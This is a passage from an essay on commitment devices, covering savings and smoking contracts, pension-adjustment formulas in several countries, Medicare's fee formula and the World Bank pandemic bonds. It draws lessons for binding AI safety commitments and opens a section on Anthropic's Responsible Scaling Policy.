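c/2 + 5(40 − c)/c

where the first term is the average effort on the day the task gets done and the second is the expected cost of waiting for that day. Someone with no present bias would set c at $20, for a total of $15. Someone with a β of 0.7 holds out for an easier day, with c at about $14.70, and the total comes to about $16. A binding deadline on the first day costs $20 on average, because it applies however busy that day turns out to be. Procrastination costs this person about $1, and the deadline that would cure it costs $4 more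 than leaving it alone.

If delay cost more than about $11 a day, the deadline would be the better choice, unless delay cost so much that the person would act at once without one. Laibson also shows that people who underestimate their bias see less reason to commit, and that a modest price for setting up the contract, $5 in his example, removes nearly all the demand.

In the model, nobody else can observe how busy the person is, so the contract cannot make an exception for bad days. When an outsider can check the reason for an exception, a commitment device can allow it and still be strict, as the locked account did by accepting a hospital bill. An if-then commitment for AI can do the same if its escape clause depends on facts that someone outside the company can verify.

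People can be bound without looking for a commitment device, so low demand for these devices doesn't mean that people are unbound. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that people also choose organisations with a good record of serving their members, and that those organisations then restrict them.

### Strictness against acceptance

| Device | Cost of backing out | Accepted | Followed through | Average effect across everyone assigned the offer |
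|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account (Ashraf and colleagues) | Savings stay locked | 28% | 50% made another deposit | +411 pesos after 12 months |
| Locked account (John) | Savings stay locked | 42% | 21% made another deposit | +148 pesos after about 4½ months |
| Binding savings plan (John) | Penalty chosen by the client | 27% | 45% completed the plan | +429 pesos after about 4½ months |
| Smoking deposit (Giné and colleagues) | Whole deposit | 11% | About 35% passed at 6 months | +3.4 to 5.7 points passing at 12 months |

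The harshest device attracted the fewest people, while Save More Tomorrow, which people could leave freely, attracted 78 per cent. This comparison is rough because the trials involved different people and different habits. John's two accounts are a better test because each person was offered one of them at random. Of those offered the stricter account, 27 per cent took it, compared with 42 per cent for the other, although the stricter account's larger opening deposit may have put some people off.

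Yet the stricter account raised average savings almost three times as much, even counting those who refused it. A commitment device that few people accept can still do more good overall than a popular one. The stricter terms mostly hurt people who agreed to them and then failed to meet them.

Commitment contracts can have low failure rates. John describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their pay on days when they missed a target. About 36 per cent chose it, and they met the target 97 per cent of the time. The workers set their own targets cautiously, while the experimenters set a large penalty. This suggests letting people choose what they promise while someone else sets the penalty for breaking it.

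### From people to organisations

John's explanation fits companies less well, because the managers who make a promise may have left by the time it falls due. Managers may also knowingly choose a weak penalty, because it gets them some of the credit for a promise while leaving them free to break it. Smokers who fail the test bear much of the harm themselves, whereas an AI company that drops a safeguard puts other people at risk, so there is less reason to let the company set the size of its own penalty.

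A penalty that is too small can fail to restrain a company, too. In the race between two companies in the first section, A gains 1 by racing while B holds back, so a forfeitable deposit, such as a financial bond, would restrain A only if it were worth more than 1. By the time a valuable model is ready, the gain from racing may be far larger than it looked when the company signed, and a perfectly rational company could then forfeit the deposit and keep racing.

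The trials provide little evidence about rules that apply to everyone. Ashraf and colleagues warn against using their results to predict the effects of a compulsory pension scheme, since their account may have helped only people who would choose it. Similarly, a safety commitment that works for AI companies that volunteer for it may work differently for a company that signs only because the law requires it.

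## Pension rules that governments set years ahead

Public pension rules apply to everyone, including people who would never have volunteered. They also raise a problem that bank contracts do not, because the parliament that passes a rule can repeal it, and often has voters who want it to.

Some of these rules raise contributions or the pension age on set dates, whatever happens in the meantime. Others use a formula that ties pensions or the pension age to a number such as life expectancy, so the size of the change depends on how that number moves. Such a formula is an if-then commitment, with an observable trigger and a fixed response.

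De Tavernier and Boulhol, who reviewed such formulas for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found at least one in about two-thirds of its member states. Much of their case for formulas is that the politicians who oppose a pension cut then have to do the persuading. Without a formula, a minister who wants to keep pensions affordable has to win a vote for a cut, whereas a formula makes the cut automatically unless opponents win a vote to stop it and explain who will pay. Workers stay in pension plans partly because leaving takes effort, and the hope is that parliaments will leave formulas in place for the same reason.

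### Britain's steps from 2 to 8 per cent

British employers must enrol workers in a pension if they are between 22 and State Pension age and earn at least £10,000 a year, though workers can opt out. A Labour government passed the law in 2008, and a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats began enrolment in October 2012. Minimum contributions, which apply to a band of earnings (£6,136 to £50,000 in 2019/20), started very low and rose twice.

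| From | Employer pays | Worker pays, including tax relief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| April 2018 | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| April 2019 | 3% | 5% | 8% |

The two increases were originally due in October 2017 and October 2018 (Pensions Policy Institute, 2020). The government delayed each by six months to line them up with the start of the tax year, and then kept to the new dates.

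The new timing also made the increases easier to bear. The Pensions Policy Institute's *Automatic enrolment minimum contribution increases and pay* (2019) compares the April 2019 increase with other changes that took effect that month. For a worker on £20,000, the increase cut take-home pay by about £219 a year after tax relief. But the tax-free allowance rose from £11,850 to £12,500, which reduced the worker's tax by £130 at the basic rate of 20 per cent. The minimum wage for people aged 25 and over also rose by nearly 5 per cent. Save More Tomorrow similarly makes the cost of saving less noticeable by raising contributions when pay rises.

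Few workers opted out when pension contributions rose. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) measures the share of newly enrolled workers who opt out within a month. That share was 9 per cent in 2016/17, when the total contribution was 2 per cent. It was still around 9 per cent in June 2018, as Kaveh reported in *DWP reveals opt-out rates 'remained consistent' with pre-contribution hike levels*, and DWP found the same rate for 2018/19 as a whole.

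That figure covers only new joiners, who had never paid the lower rate, so people who were already saving are a better test. Corporate Adviser's *Govt figures show AE opt-outs remain low* reports that 0.76 per cent of savers stopped contributing in the first quarter after the April 2019 increase, compared with 0.72 per cent a year earlier. By the end of 2018, 87 per cent of eligible employees were saving in a workplace pension, up from 55 per cent in 2012.

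Most of the American employees in Choi and colleagues' study, by contrast, refused their first automatic increase. One likely reason is that they could stay in the plan at the old rate. The British steps raised the legal minimum, and employers have no duty to keep anyone in at a lower rate. A worker who objects to paying 5 per cent generally has to leave the plan and lose the employer's 3 per cent as well. The low British figures therefore show that few people thought the step was worth leaving over, not that they welcomed it.

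Governments can still end such schemes. Between 2023 and 2025 Ireland introduced automatic enrolment and Lithuania abolished it, according to the OECD's *Recent pension reforms*.

### Raising the pension age by timetable

In 1983 Social Security, the American public pension system, was close to running out of money. Congress passed a rescue package that raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. The increase began with people born in 1938, who were about 45 at the time and could first claim a pension in 2000. The age rose by two months for each year of birth until it reached 66, paused there, and started rising again with people born in 1955. The last step applies to people born in 1960, who turn 67 in 2027. No Congress has changed the schedule in the 43 years since it passed.

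The long delay must have helped, since nobody near retirement lost anything, but the law had other advantages. A Democratic House and a Republican Senate passed it and Ronald Reagan signed it, so neither party could easily campaign against it. To repeal it, both chambers and usually the president would have to agree. People can still claim a pension at 62, though with a deduction of 30 per cent instead of 20. The change therefore works as a smaller pension at any given age, which is harder to notice than a ban on retiring.

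In 2012 Poland's governing parties passed a similar law, but with much less delay before it took effect. It raised the pension age to 67, from 65 for men and 60 for women. The first increases took effect in January 2013, and the pension ages were then to rise by three months a year, reaching 67 for men in 2020 and for women in 2040. The main opposition party, Law and Justice, voted against the law, and the trade union Solidarity protested against it. Law and Justice promised to undo it, won the 2015 elections, and restored the old ages from October 2017.

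The American law had more notice and more support, so we can't tell from these two cases which mattered. Czechia's plan had long notice but no lasting support. In 2011 the country decided that once the pension age reached 65 in 2030, it would rise by two months a year indefinitely. De Tavernier and Boulhol point out that this was faster than the expected rise in any country that ties the age to life expectancy. In 2016, 14 years before the first of these increases was due, the government capped the age at 65.

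Long notice may even make repeal easier. Cancelling a measure 14 years before it takes effect leaves no gap in the current year's budget, and most of the people who will have to pay for the cancellation are not yet thinking about pensions. But the problem remained, and Czechia has since passed another law raising the retirement age to 67 by 2056, or by roughly one month a year after 2030.

A timetable that lasts may also turn out to be too weak. When the United States made its plan, officials expected Social Security's reserves to last until 2057, but by 2021 they expected the reserves to run out in 2033. Benefits would then fall suddenly by 24 per cent, because the system may not borrow. The pension age kept rising on schedule, but the schedule had no provision for adjusting to the worsening forecast.

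The one small formula in the 1983 package applies if the main reserve falls below 20 per cent of a year's spending. Pensions then rise with wages or prices, whichever has risen less. Weaver (2011), in *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*, calls this very weak because it starts only when the reserve is nearly empty and saves little even then.

### How Sweden's balance ratio works

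Sweden has a much stronger formula. The state credits each worker's contributions to an account that exists only on paper, and uses the money to pay today's pensioners. The accounts normally grow in line with average wages, and pensions grow at the same rate minus a fixed deduction. The system can still run into deficit, because if the number of workers falls while the average wage keeps rising, the state's pension obligations grow faster than its income. Sweden had ruled out raising contributions, so it had to hold down pensions instead.

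Every year the Swedish Pensions Agency calculates

balance ratio = (contribution assets + buffer fund) / pension liabilities

The liabilities are all the pensions that people have earned so far. The buffer fund is money the system has invested, at market value. The contribution assets are an estimate of what future contributions are worth. Settergren (2019), in *Reasons, design and performance of the Swedish automatic balance mechanism*, explains that the agency calculates this estimate without forecasting anything. It uses the gap between the average age at which people pay money in and the average age at which they draw it out, both weighted by the sums involved. If those ages are 42 and 72, a krona stays in the system for 30 years on average, and the contribution assets are 30 times the current year's contributions.

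If the ratio falls below 1, a mechanism popularly known as the brake slows the growth of accounts and pensions. Suppose the contribution assets are 88 and the buffer fund is 10, so that total assets are 98, against liabilities of 100. The ratio is 0.98. If wages have grown by 3 per cent, workers' accounts grow by

1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094

or just under 1 per cent. Pensioners do worse. Their pensions always grow more slowly than wages, by 1.6 per cent a year, because the system pays that growth in advance through a higher starting pension. In a normal year with 3 per cent wage growth they would get 1.03 / 1.016, a rise of about 1.4 per cent. With the brake on they get 1.0094 / 1.016, a cut of about 0.65 per cent. A deficit of only 2 per cent is therefore enough to make the monthly payment smaller.

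The formula also works in the other direction. If the ratio is 1.01 the following year, accounts and pensions grow 1 per cent faster than normal, which brings them to 0.98 × 1.01, or about 99 per cent of where they would have been without the brake. The faster growth continues until they have fully caught up, but pensioners do not get back the money they missed in the meantime.

Parliament does not vote on any of this. Settergren, the agency's head of analysis, says the designers considered rules that relied on forecasts and human judgement but thought them unwise, because they expected such rules, or the people applying them, to give way under political pressure once the judgement was that pensions had to fall. The agency therefore uses only past data. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Mathematical description of the balance ratio* shows that the ratio for a given year is based on figures from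 two years earlier.

### What happened when the brake came on

The 2008 financial crisis cost the buffer fund 194 billion kronor, more than a fifth of its value. Because of the two-year lag, pensions were due to fall by an expected 3.3 per cent in 2010, and Sweden had a general election that September.

According to Weaver, a former Social Democratic finance minister then proposed putting 200 billion kronor of tax money into the system to keep the brake from coming on. The social affairs minister raised the possibility of compensating pensioners from the state budget. The question went to a working group of the five parties that had agreed the pension reform in the 1990s, which had kept meeting ever since. The group added no new money and kept the brake, but made one change to the formula, valuing the buffer fund at its average over three years instead of its latest market price.

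Pensions then fell in 2010, 2011 and 2014. Settergren reports that the government cut taxes on pensioners each time, which offset part or all of the loss. The tax cuts moved some of the cost of keeping the pension system solvent to the general budget. De Tavernier and Boulhol note that systems like Sweden's exist partly to prevent such transfers.

Weaver, writing in January 2011, saw the episode as a sign of substantial resilience. Settergren is more doubtful and thinks the tax cuts may be a sign that legislators do not accept the rule. Both views fit the facts, because parliament let the formula balance the pension system's books but was less willing to let it make pensioners bear the cost.

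Since 2017 the system has spread each correction over three years, which makes cuts less likely. In the example above, the ratio of 0.98 would now take only a third of 2 per cent off growth in the first year. Pensions would rise by about 0.7 per cent instead of falling by 0.65 per cent, though they would still fall relative to wages.

By 2018 accounts and pensions had caught up, and the brake stopped applying. At the end of 2024 the ratio stood at 1.1695. According to European Pensions' *75-year projections confirm long-term financial stability of Swedish income pension system*, the buffer fund would have to lose about 89 per cent of its value before the brake applied again. Those two numbers imply that contribution assets alone would cover only about 98 per cent of liabilities. The whole surplus comes from the buffer fund, so good investment returns contributed to the recovery.

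Sweden now also has a rule for surpluses. The pensions magazine IPE reports that under a law in force since August 2026, the pension system has a surplus to distribute when the ratio exceeds 1.15. Starting in 2027, the system will release a third of any surplus and keep the rest as a buffer. The same cross-party group agreed the plan, and nobody in parliament tabled a motion against it. Without such a rule, each party would have had a reason to promise pensioners the surplus at the next election.

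### Germany's overridden formula

In 1997 Germany's centre-right coalition under Helmut Kohl passed a "demographic factor", a formula that would have lowered pensions as people lived longer. The Social Democrats refused to help draft it because an election was due in 1998. They campaigned against it, won and withdrew it. In 2004, still in government and still short of money, they passed their own formula, called the "sustainability factor".

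This second formula is still in the law. It cuts each year's pension increase by 0.25 percentage points for every 1 per cent rise in the number of pensioners relative to contributors. If wages grow by 3 per cent and the ratio of pensioners to contributors rises by 2 per cent, pensions rise by about 2.5 per cent, ignoring other terms. The formula was meant to keep contributions below 22 per cent of pay until 2030 while letting pensions gradually fall behind wages.

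Governments soon began to interfere with the results. In 2008 the full calculation would have raised pensions by 0.46 per cent. A coalition of the two largest parties, with an election due the next year, suspended one of the other terms for two years and raised them by 1.1 per cent. Weaver puts the cost at €2.6 billion over 2008 and 2009. The coalition said it would make up the suspended deductions in 2012 and 2013.

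German law also forbids cuts in the money value of pensions. In 2005, 2006 and 2010 the formula would have cut pensions, so they stayed flat instead, and later increases were smaller until the system had recovered the difference. At the end of 2018 parliament suspended this catch-up rule. It also guaranteed that the pension level would not fall below 48 per cent until 2025. The pension level compares the pension of someone who earned the average wage for 45 years with the current average wage.

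In December 2025, parliament extended the guarantee to 2031, as the German Federal Government's *To keep pensions stable, reliable and fair* explains. Without the extension, the pension level would have fallen to about 47 per cent by that year, according to the German Federal Government's *Absolute majority in favour of the 2025 pension package* (2025). The federal budget has to pay for the difference of one percentage point. *Kurzexpertise Rentenpaket 2025* (2025), which is critical of the package, estimates that pensions already absorb about a quarter of federal tax revenue and that the package would push this above 30 per cent. De Tavernier and Boulhol expected population ageing to hit Germany hardest between about 2025 and 2035. Parliament has therefore suspended the formula's main effect for much of the period when it was most needed.

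Germany's timetable for raising the pension age has fared better. In 2007 the same coalition of the two largest parties decided to raise the age gradually from 65 to 67, and the increase has gone ahead. Parliament weakened it in the mid-2010s by letting people with 45 years of contributions retire at 63 on a full pension. In June 2026 a government-appointed panel proposed ending that exemption and tying the pension age to life expectancy after all. The Associated Press's *Germany's leader pledges to reform a creaking pension system* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair as expecting a rise of about six months per decade.

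The same country, with the same parties, thus kept its scheduled rise in the pension age but overrode the formula that limits yearly pension increases. The most likely reason is that the two rules affect different people, rather than that one is a schedule and the other a formula. The higher pension age affects people who are still working and can plan for it. The sustainability factor lowers the increase for every current pensioner each July, and most of them can't go back to work to make up the difference. An AI developer with a finished model is in a similar position to the pensioners, since a new restriction takes away something it already has. A restriction on models that nobody has started training leaves developers time to plan, and would probably meet less resistance.

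### Which features made rules last

| Rule | Who backed it | Time to first effect | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pension age, 1983 | Both main parties | 17 years | Unchanged |
| British contribution steps, 2008 | Government, with broad support | 10 years to first increase | Six months late, then kept |
| German pension age, 2007 | Both main parties | 5 years | Kept, with an exemption |
| Swedish balance ratio, around 2000 | Five parties | About 10 years | Kept, softened, partly offset by tax cuts |
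| German sustainability factor, 2004 | Government, with most parties accepting the need | 1 year | Still law, overridden for long periods |
| German demographic factor, 1997 | Governing parties | About 1 year | Withdrawn |
| Czech rise beyond 65, 2011 | Governing parties | 19 years | Dropped after 5 years |
| Polish pension age, 2012 | Governing parties | Under 1 year | Repealed |
| Spanish pension index, 2013 | Governing party | Under 1 year | Suspended |

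Cross-party support distinguishes the pension rules that lasted from those that failed better than any other factor. The four rules that only the governing side backed all failed within about six years, and every rule with wider backing is still law. Nine cases can't prove much, particularly because researchers pay special attention to reversals. Parties may also find it easier to agree on rules that hurt people less, and those rules may last because they are mild.

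Parties can still weaken a widely backed rule together, as Germany's two largest parties did in 2008. Weaver thinks this is a bigger danger than outright repeal, especially when the losses are large or an election is near. In this account, automatic rules last when the parties behind them act like a cartel and none breaks ranks to win votes. Sweden's standing working group helped to hold the cartel together. In Germany, a party to the left of the Social Democrats was free to attack every cut, which made restraint harder for the Social Democrats.

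Raising the pension age in small steps helps less than one might expect. Poland raised it by only three months a year, and voters still threw out the government that had introduced the increases. There is better evidence that large steps cause problems. Italy planned to adjust its pensions for longer lives only once every ten years, with political approval each time. By 2005, when the first adjustment was due, it had become so large that the government postponed it until 2010. Postponing a cut makes the next one larger, as also happened with the formula for doctors' fees in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people.

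Rules that cut pensions already in payment seem more likely to last if they also let pensions recover later. Spain's index was supposed to match pensions to the system's income, with a minimum annual increase of 0.25 per cent. Every year from 2014 to 2017 pensioners got the minimum, which was below inflation by the end of that period, and forecasts suggested that this would continue. After large protests and a change of government, parliament went back to inflation-linked increases. A formula that produces a cut every year amounts to a decision to cut pensions, and voters eventually treat it as one. Swedish pensioners had also lost money, but their formula provided for faster growth once the deficit had gone, and pensions did then grow faster. De Tavernier and Boulhol conclude that a formula should deal with future trends, and that a country whose system is already in deficit should first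 close the gap by ordinary legislation.

Publishing a pension system's accounts can protect its rules from political interference, but it can also make those rules harder to pass. Sweden publishes a yearly balance sheet for the system and sends every worker a forecast of their own pension, so politicians can't easily hide what an intervention would cost. But Weaver points out that a government that spells out future losses may never get the rule passed, and that the Swedish reform succeeded partly because it was too complicated for most voters to follow. Publishing forecasts also does little unless reaching a set threshold triggers a response. The United States has published gloomy forecasts for Social Security for years without Congress acting on them.

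Canada's public pension plan has an unusual rule for dealing with funding shortfalls. Every three years the Chief Actuary calculates the contribution rate the plan needs over the next 75 years. If the legal rate is too low, the federal and provincial finance ministers have to agree on a remedy. If they can't agree, contributions automatically rise by half the shortfall and pensions stop rising with prices for three years. For instance, if the legal rate were 9.9 per cent and the required rate were 10.5 per cent, contributions would rise by 0.3 percentage points. Canada has never had to use this rule, so nobody knows whether it would survive a real shortfall.

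The first review under this rule produced a scandal. In 1998, the government dismissed the Chief Actuary, Bernard Dussault, shortly before his report was due. His preliminary figures had suggested that contributions were too low by 0.1 per cent of pay. Dussault said finance officials had pressed him to change his assumptions, and the government denied that his conclusions were a reason for the dismissal. A consultant finished the report and found that contributions were 0.1 per cent too high. Small changes in assumptions about births or wages can easily move a 75-year projection by that much, and in this case they determined whether the rule applied.

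Sweden's use of past data leaves much less room for this kind of argument. AI companies and governments mostly can't rely on past data in the same way, because testing for a dangerous capability means judging what a model could help someone do. Their position is closer to Canada's, where much depends on who makes the estimate and who can dismiss that person.

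## Two automatic triggers that did not work as planned

A government can refuse to act on an automatic rule even when nobody disputes the number that triggers it. From 2002, the formula for doctors' fees in Medicare, the American health insurance programme, required a cut every year. Congress accepted the first cut, blocked all the others and repealed the formula in 2015. The pandemic bonds that the World Bank sold in 2017 failed for a different reason. Everyone followed the conditions exactly, so the bonds paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 1,800 people in a year.

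### How Medicare set doctors' fees

Medicare pays doctors from a list of fees for more than 7,000 services. The list fixes the price of each service but not how many services doctors provide, so total spending can rise even when fees don't. An earlier formula set yearly spending targets, but exceeding them had little consequence. In 1997 Congress replaced it with the Sustainable Growth Rate, which added up all spending since 1996 and compared it with the sum of all the targets. Later fees had to be cut to make up for overspending in any one year.

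The Congressional Budget Office's *The Sustainable Growth Rate Formula for Setting Medicare’s Physician Payment Rates* (2006) shows how the spending targets were calculated. Spending in the base year was $48.9 billion. Each new target was the previous one, adjusted for doctors' costs, the number of patients, economic growth per person and changes in the law. For 1998 these adjustments added 3.2 per cent, so the target was 48.9 × 1.032 = $50.5 billion, and the cumulative target was 48.9 + 50.5 = $99.4 billion.

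If spending matched the targets, fees rose in line with doctors' costs. If it was lower, they rose faster, and if it was higher, they rose more slowly or fell. The law limited this adjustment to between +3 and −7 per cent a year. By the end of 2005, cumulative spending was about $30 billion over the target, and without the limit the adjustment would have been −21 per cent. Doctors' costs had risen by 2.8 per cent, so the change due in 2006 was

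1.028 × 0.93 = 0.956

or a cut of 4.4 per cent.

The formula was popular enough while it raised doctors' fees. Strong economic growth pushed up the early targets, and fees rose by 5.5 per cent in 2000 and 5 per cent in 2001, more than twice as fast as doctors' costs. Then the economy slowed while spending on doctors grew faster, and in 2002 fees fell by 4.8 per cent, the only cut doctors ever took under the formula.

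### How skipped cuts pile up

Suppose Medicare spends 100 a year on doctors, the target is 97 every year, and the number of treatments stays the same. A 3 per cent fee cut in the first year would keep spending on target from then on. If Congress skips that cut, Medicare spends 100 in the first year. The target for the first two years combined is 194, so only 94 is left for the second year, and the cut needed rises to 6 per cent.

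| Year | Cumulative target | Already spent if Congress skips every cut | Left for this year | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 0 | 97 | 3% |
| 2 | 194 | 100 | 94 | 6% |
| 3 | 291 | 200 | 91 | 9% |
| 4 | 388 | 300 | 88 | 12% |

The limit of 7 per cent a year spread the repayment over a longer period, until Congress removed that protection at the end of 2006. From then on, each law that blocked a cut also required fees to drop, when the law expired, to the level they would have reached without it. The 5 per cent cut that Congress blocked for 2007 was therefore due again in 2008, on top of a new one of about 5.4 per cent. Together they came to 10.1 per cent (0.95 × 0.946 = 0.899). The cut due was 21.3 per cent by 2010 and 27.4 per cent for 2012.

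Congress had a budgetary reason to write the laws this way. Its forecasters have to assume that current law will take effect, including any cuts scheduled for later. In 2006 they estimated that raising fees by 1 per cent for 2007 would cost $31 billion over ten years if the spending target rose as well, but only $6 billion if the target stayed the same, because deeper cuts later would recover most of the money. Replacing the formula with increases that matched doctors' costs would have cost $218 billion. Postponement looked cheap only because the estimates assumed that a future Congress would accept cuts the present one had refused.

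Between 2003 and April 2014, Congress passed 17 laws postponing the cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). Five of them covered 2010 alone, and two of those covered a single month each.

### Why Congress blocked the cuts and kept the formula

There were good reasons to block the cuts. The formula changed every doctor's fees by the same percentage, which created a collective action problem. A doctor who ordered fewer scans lost the income from them and still took the same fee cut as everyone else. The Budget Office also saw considerable evidence that doctors respond to lower fees by providing more services, or more complex ones. Until 2010 the target included drugs that doctors administer, although cutting doctors' fees did not change the price of those drugs. A cut of 20 per cent or more might have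 driven doctors out of Medicare without dealing with the cause of the overspending.

These faults explain why Congress might have wanted a different formula. The Research Service says Congress kept this one for so long because it had no agreed replacement and because of the estimated cost of repeal. Both obstacles shrank after 2012. The estimated cost of freezing fees for ten years fell from $273 billion in July 2012 to $138 billion the following February, mainly because spending on doctors had slowed, and the committees responsible began to agree on a replacement. In March 2015, with a 21 per cent cut pending, the House voted for repeal by 392 to 37, and the Senate followed in April by 92 to 8 (American College of Physicians, ACP 2015). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)* (2015), the new law set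 increases of 0.5 per cent a year for 2016 to 2019 and none for the next six years.

The threat of cuts under the old formula may still have held fees down and so restrained spending somewhat, though not in the way the formula's designers intended. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* lists yearly changes that add up to a rise of only about 9 per cent between 2003 and 2014. Doctors facing a 20 per cent cut had reason to welcome a freeze.

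### Moving the deficit targets

Congress had already tried to bind itself in the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of 1985, which set a limit on the federal deficit that fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. In most of those years, a forecast deficit more than $10 billion over the limit would trigger automatic spending cuts, half of them in defence.

In 1987 Congress moved the date for a balanced budget to 1993 and raised the deficit limit for 1989 from $72 billion to $136 billion. It had to rewrite the act anyway because the Supreme Court had struck down the mechanism for ordering the cuts, but the targets had also proved harder to reach than expected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011). By 1990 the forecast deficit was $147.3 billion against a limit of $64 billion. Automatic cuts would have reduced every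 programme without special protection by about a third, so Congress and the president replaced the targets instead. The automatic cuts had begun in three earlier years, but *Budget Sequesters* (Keith, 2004) found that the deficit in those years still exceeded the target by about $60 billion on average.

Phil Gramm, one of the three senators, later said that the cuts were never meant to happen and that the aim was to force a compromise. In 1990 the threat helped produce a compromise plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. The law that carried out the plan also had a better trigger, which limited the cost of new legislation, which Congress controls, rather than the size of the deficit, which also depends on the economy. No automatic cuts occurred after 1991, although from 2000 onwards Congress passed special laws to avoid some.

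### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The pandemic bonds grew out of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, when governments and aid agencies struggled to raise money quickly. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the cost of an effective response rose from $5 million in the first month to $490 million four months later. An automatic trigger could save time by settling in advance when to pay. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) adds that it protects the decision from the political pressure that builds up in a crisis.

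In July 2017 the World Bank sold investors $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts with insurers. Investors received high interest, and donors paid the insurance premiums. If an outbreak met the conditions within three years, investors would lose some or all of their money and the Bank would give it to the world's poorest countries. Otherwise, investors would get their money back.

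Nobody knew which disease would cause the next pandemic, so the bonds covered several, including new strains of influenza, coronaviruses and Ebola. That part of the design worked, since a coronavirus did cause the next pandemic. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions that all had to be met for a coronavirus payout.

| Condition | What it required |
|---|---|
| Waiting period | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
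| Cases | At least 250, with laboratory confirmation or similar for more than 20% of the total |
| Deaths | At least 250 in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank |
| Spread across borders | At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries |
| Growth | Exponential growth in cases, measured over two weeks by an outside firm, AIR Worldwide |

### Why Ebola in the Congo released no bond money

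An Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. By December, Artemis, a news service on catastrophe insurance, reported that confirmed deaths had passed the level for a 30 per cent payout from the bonds that covered Ebola. With the matching insurance contracts, that payout would have been $45 million. But a payout also required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people had died in neighbouring Uganda. In August 2019, Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In on Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out* put the death toll above 1,800, while bondholders were still collecting interest.

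The rule was clear, but it was a poor guide to when the money would do the most good. Responders have the best chance of stopping an outbreak before it spreads abroad, but this condition made them wait for the money until people had died in two countries. It also depended on official death counts, which tend to be least reliable in the countries that most need help. The drafters may have been thinking of West Africa, where Ebola had struck several countries at once.

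The bonds' automatic trigger released nothing for two Ebola outbreaks in the Congo. The World Bank paid $61.4 million towards them, $50 million of it for the larger one, from a separate pool of donors' cash that a committee could release at its discretion. The bonds arguably still served their purpose, which Madhav and colleagues list as financing the response to epidemics in several countries, not outbreaks in one. But a World Bank adviser, Mukesh Chawla, also defended the facility as a source of early, rapid funding before large-scale aid arrived, and in the Congo that funding came only from the committee's pool.

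### A payment for COVID-19 after 17 weeks

For COVID-19, the 12 weeks began on 31 December 2019, when China told the World Health Organization about the outbreak, and ended on 24 March 2020. The growth test then needed two weeks of data and a few days of analysis, so the Center for Global Development put the minimum wait at more than 14 weeks. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* reported in mid-April that the first test had failed. The next test passed, and AIR Worldwide announced on 17 April that the outbreak had met every condition.

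On 27 April the facility allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The total was the most the bonds and insurance contracts could pay for a coronavirus. The last of the money reached the countries by the end of September.

The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62 per cent of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions, so the payment came fairly early for them. This is fair, but countries that do little testing also report few cases. Tacheva and colleagues cite an argument by Zhu that the money would have achieved more before the virus arrived, when countries could still prepare their hospitals and try to keep it out, but the rules excluded countries that had no cases yet.

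### Would investors have accepted looser conditions?

One defence of the design is that investors would not have bought the bonds if the risk of losing their money had been much higher. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) describes the conditions as a balance between investors' wish to keep receiving interest and the Bank's need to pay out. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist and a critic of the bonds, agrees that making them attractive to investors meant making a payout less likely, as quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*.

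This argument is mostly about price. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for three years of cover worth up to $425 million, or about 8 per cent of the cover per year. If looser conditions had given investors a 10 per cent chance each year of losing everything, they would have needed an annual premium of at least 10 per cent to break even. Donors could have paid more or bought less cover.

The defence also doesn't explain why payouts had to depend on a second country, only why they had to be rare. A condition such as 1,000 deaths in any one country might have been met about as rarely, and it would have released money for the Congo.

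### Who could change the rule

Congress wrote the Medicare formula and could suspend it with an ordinary law, as doctors and many of their patients wanted. The World Bank had signed contracts with investors, so it could not simply drop the second-country condition once 1,800 people had died. It did not renew the bonds when they expired in July 2020.

The Medicare formula was a weak restraint because Congress could easily override it, but this also let Congress stop a badly designed rule from cutting fees by 27 per cent. The bonds were much harder to override, so a drafting mistake stayed in force for three years. Anyone writing a binding AI rule faces the same risk of locking in a mistake, because the conditions have to describe a danger that nobody has yet seen. Drafting may be even harder for AI, because people can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold at all.

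One partial solution is to allow discretion in one direction only. The World Bank's committee could pay out cash before an outbreak met the bond conditions, but an outside firm determined whether the outbreak had met them. Similarly, a law could let a regulator demand a safeguard before an AI model reaches the threshold, but not waive it afterwards. That would help when a trigger comes too late, as in the Congo, but not when the measure itself does harm, as the largest Medicare cuts probably would have.

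## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first document of its kind from an AI developer. The company promised in it to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and could change the text with its board's approval, so it had about as much control over the policy as Congress had over the formula for doctors' fees. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, which had never forced it to stop.

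### Safety levels and the implied pause

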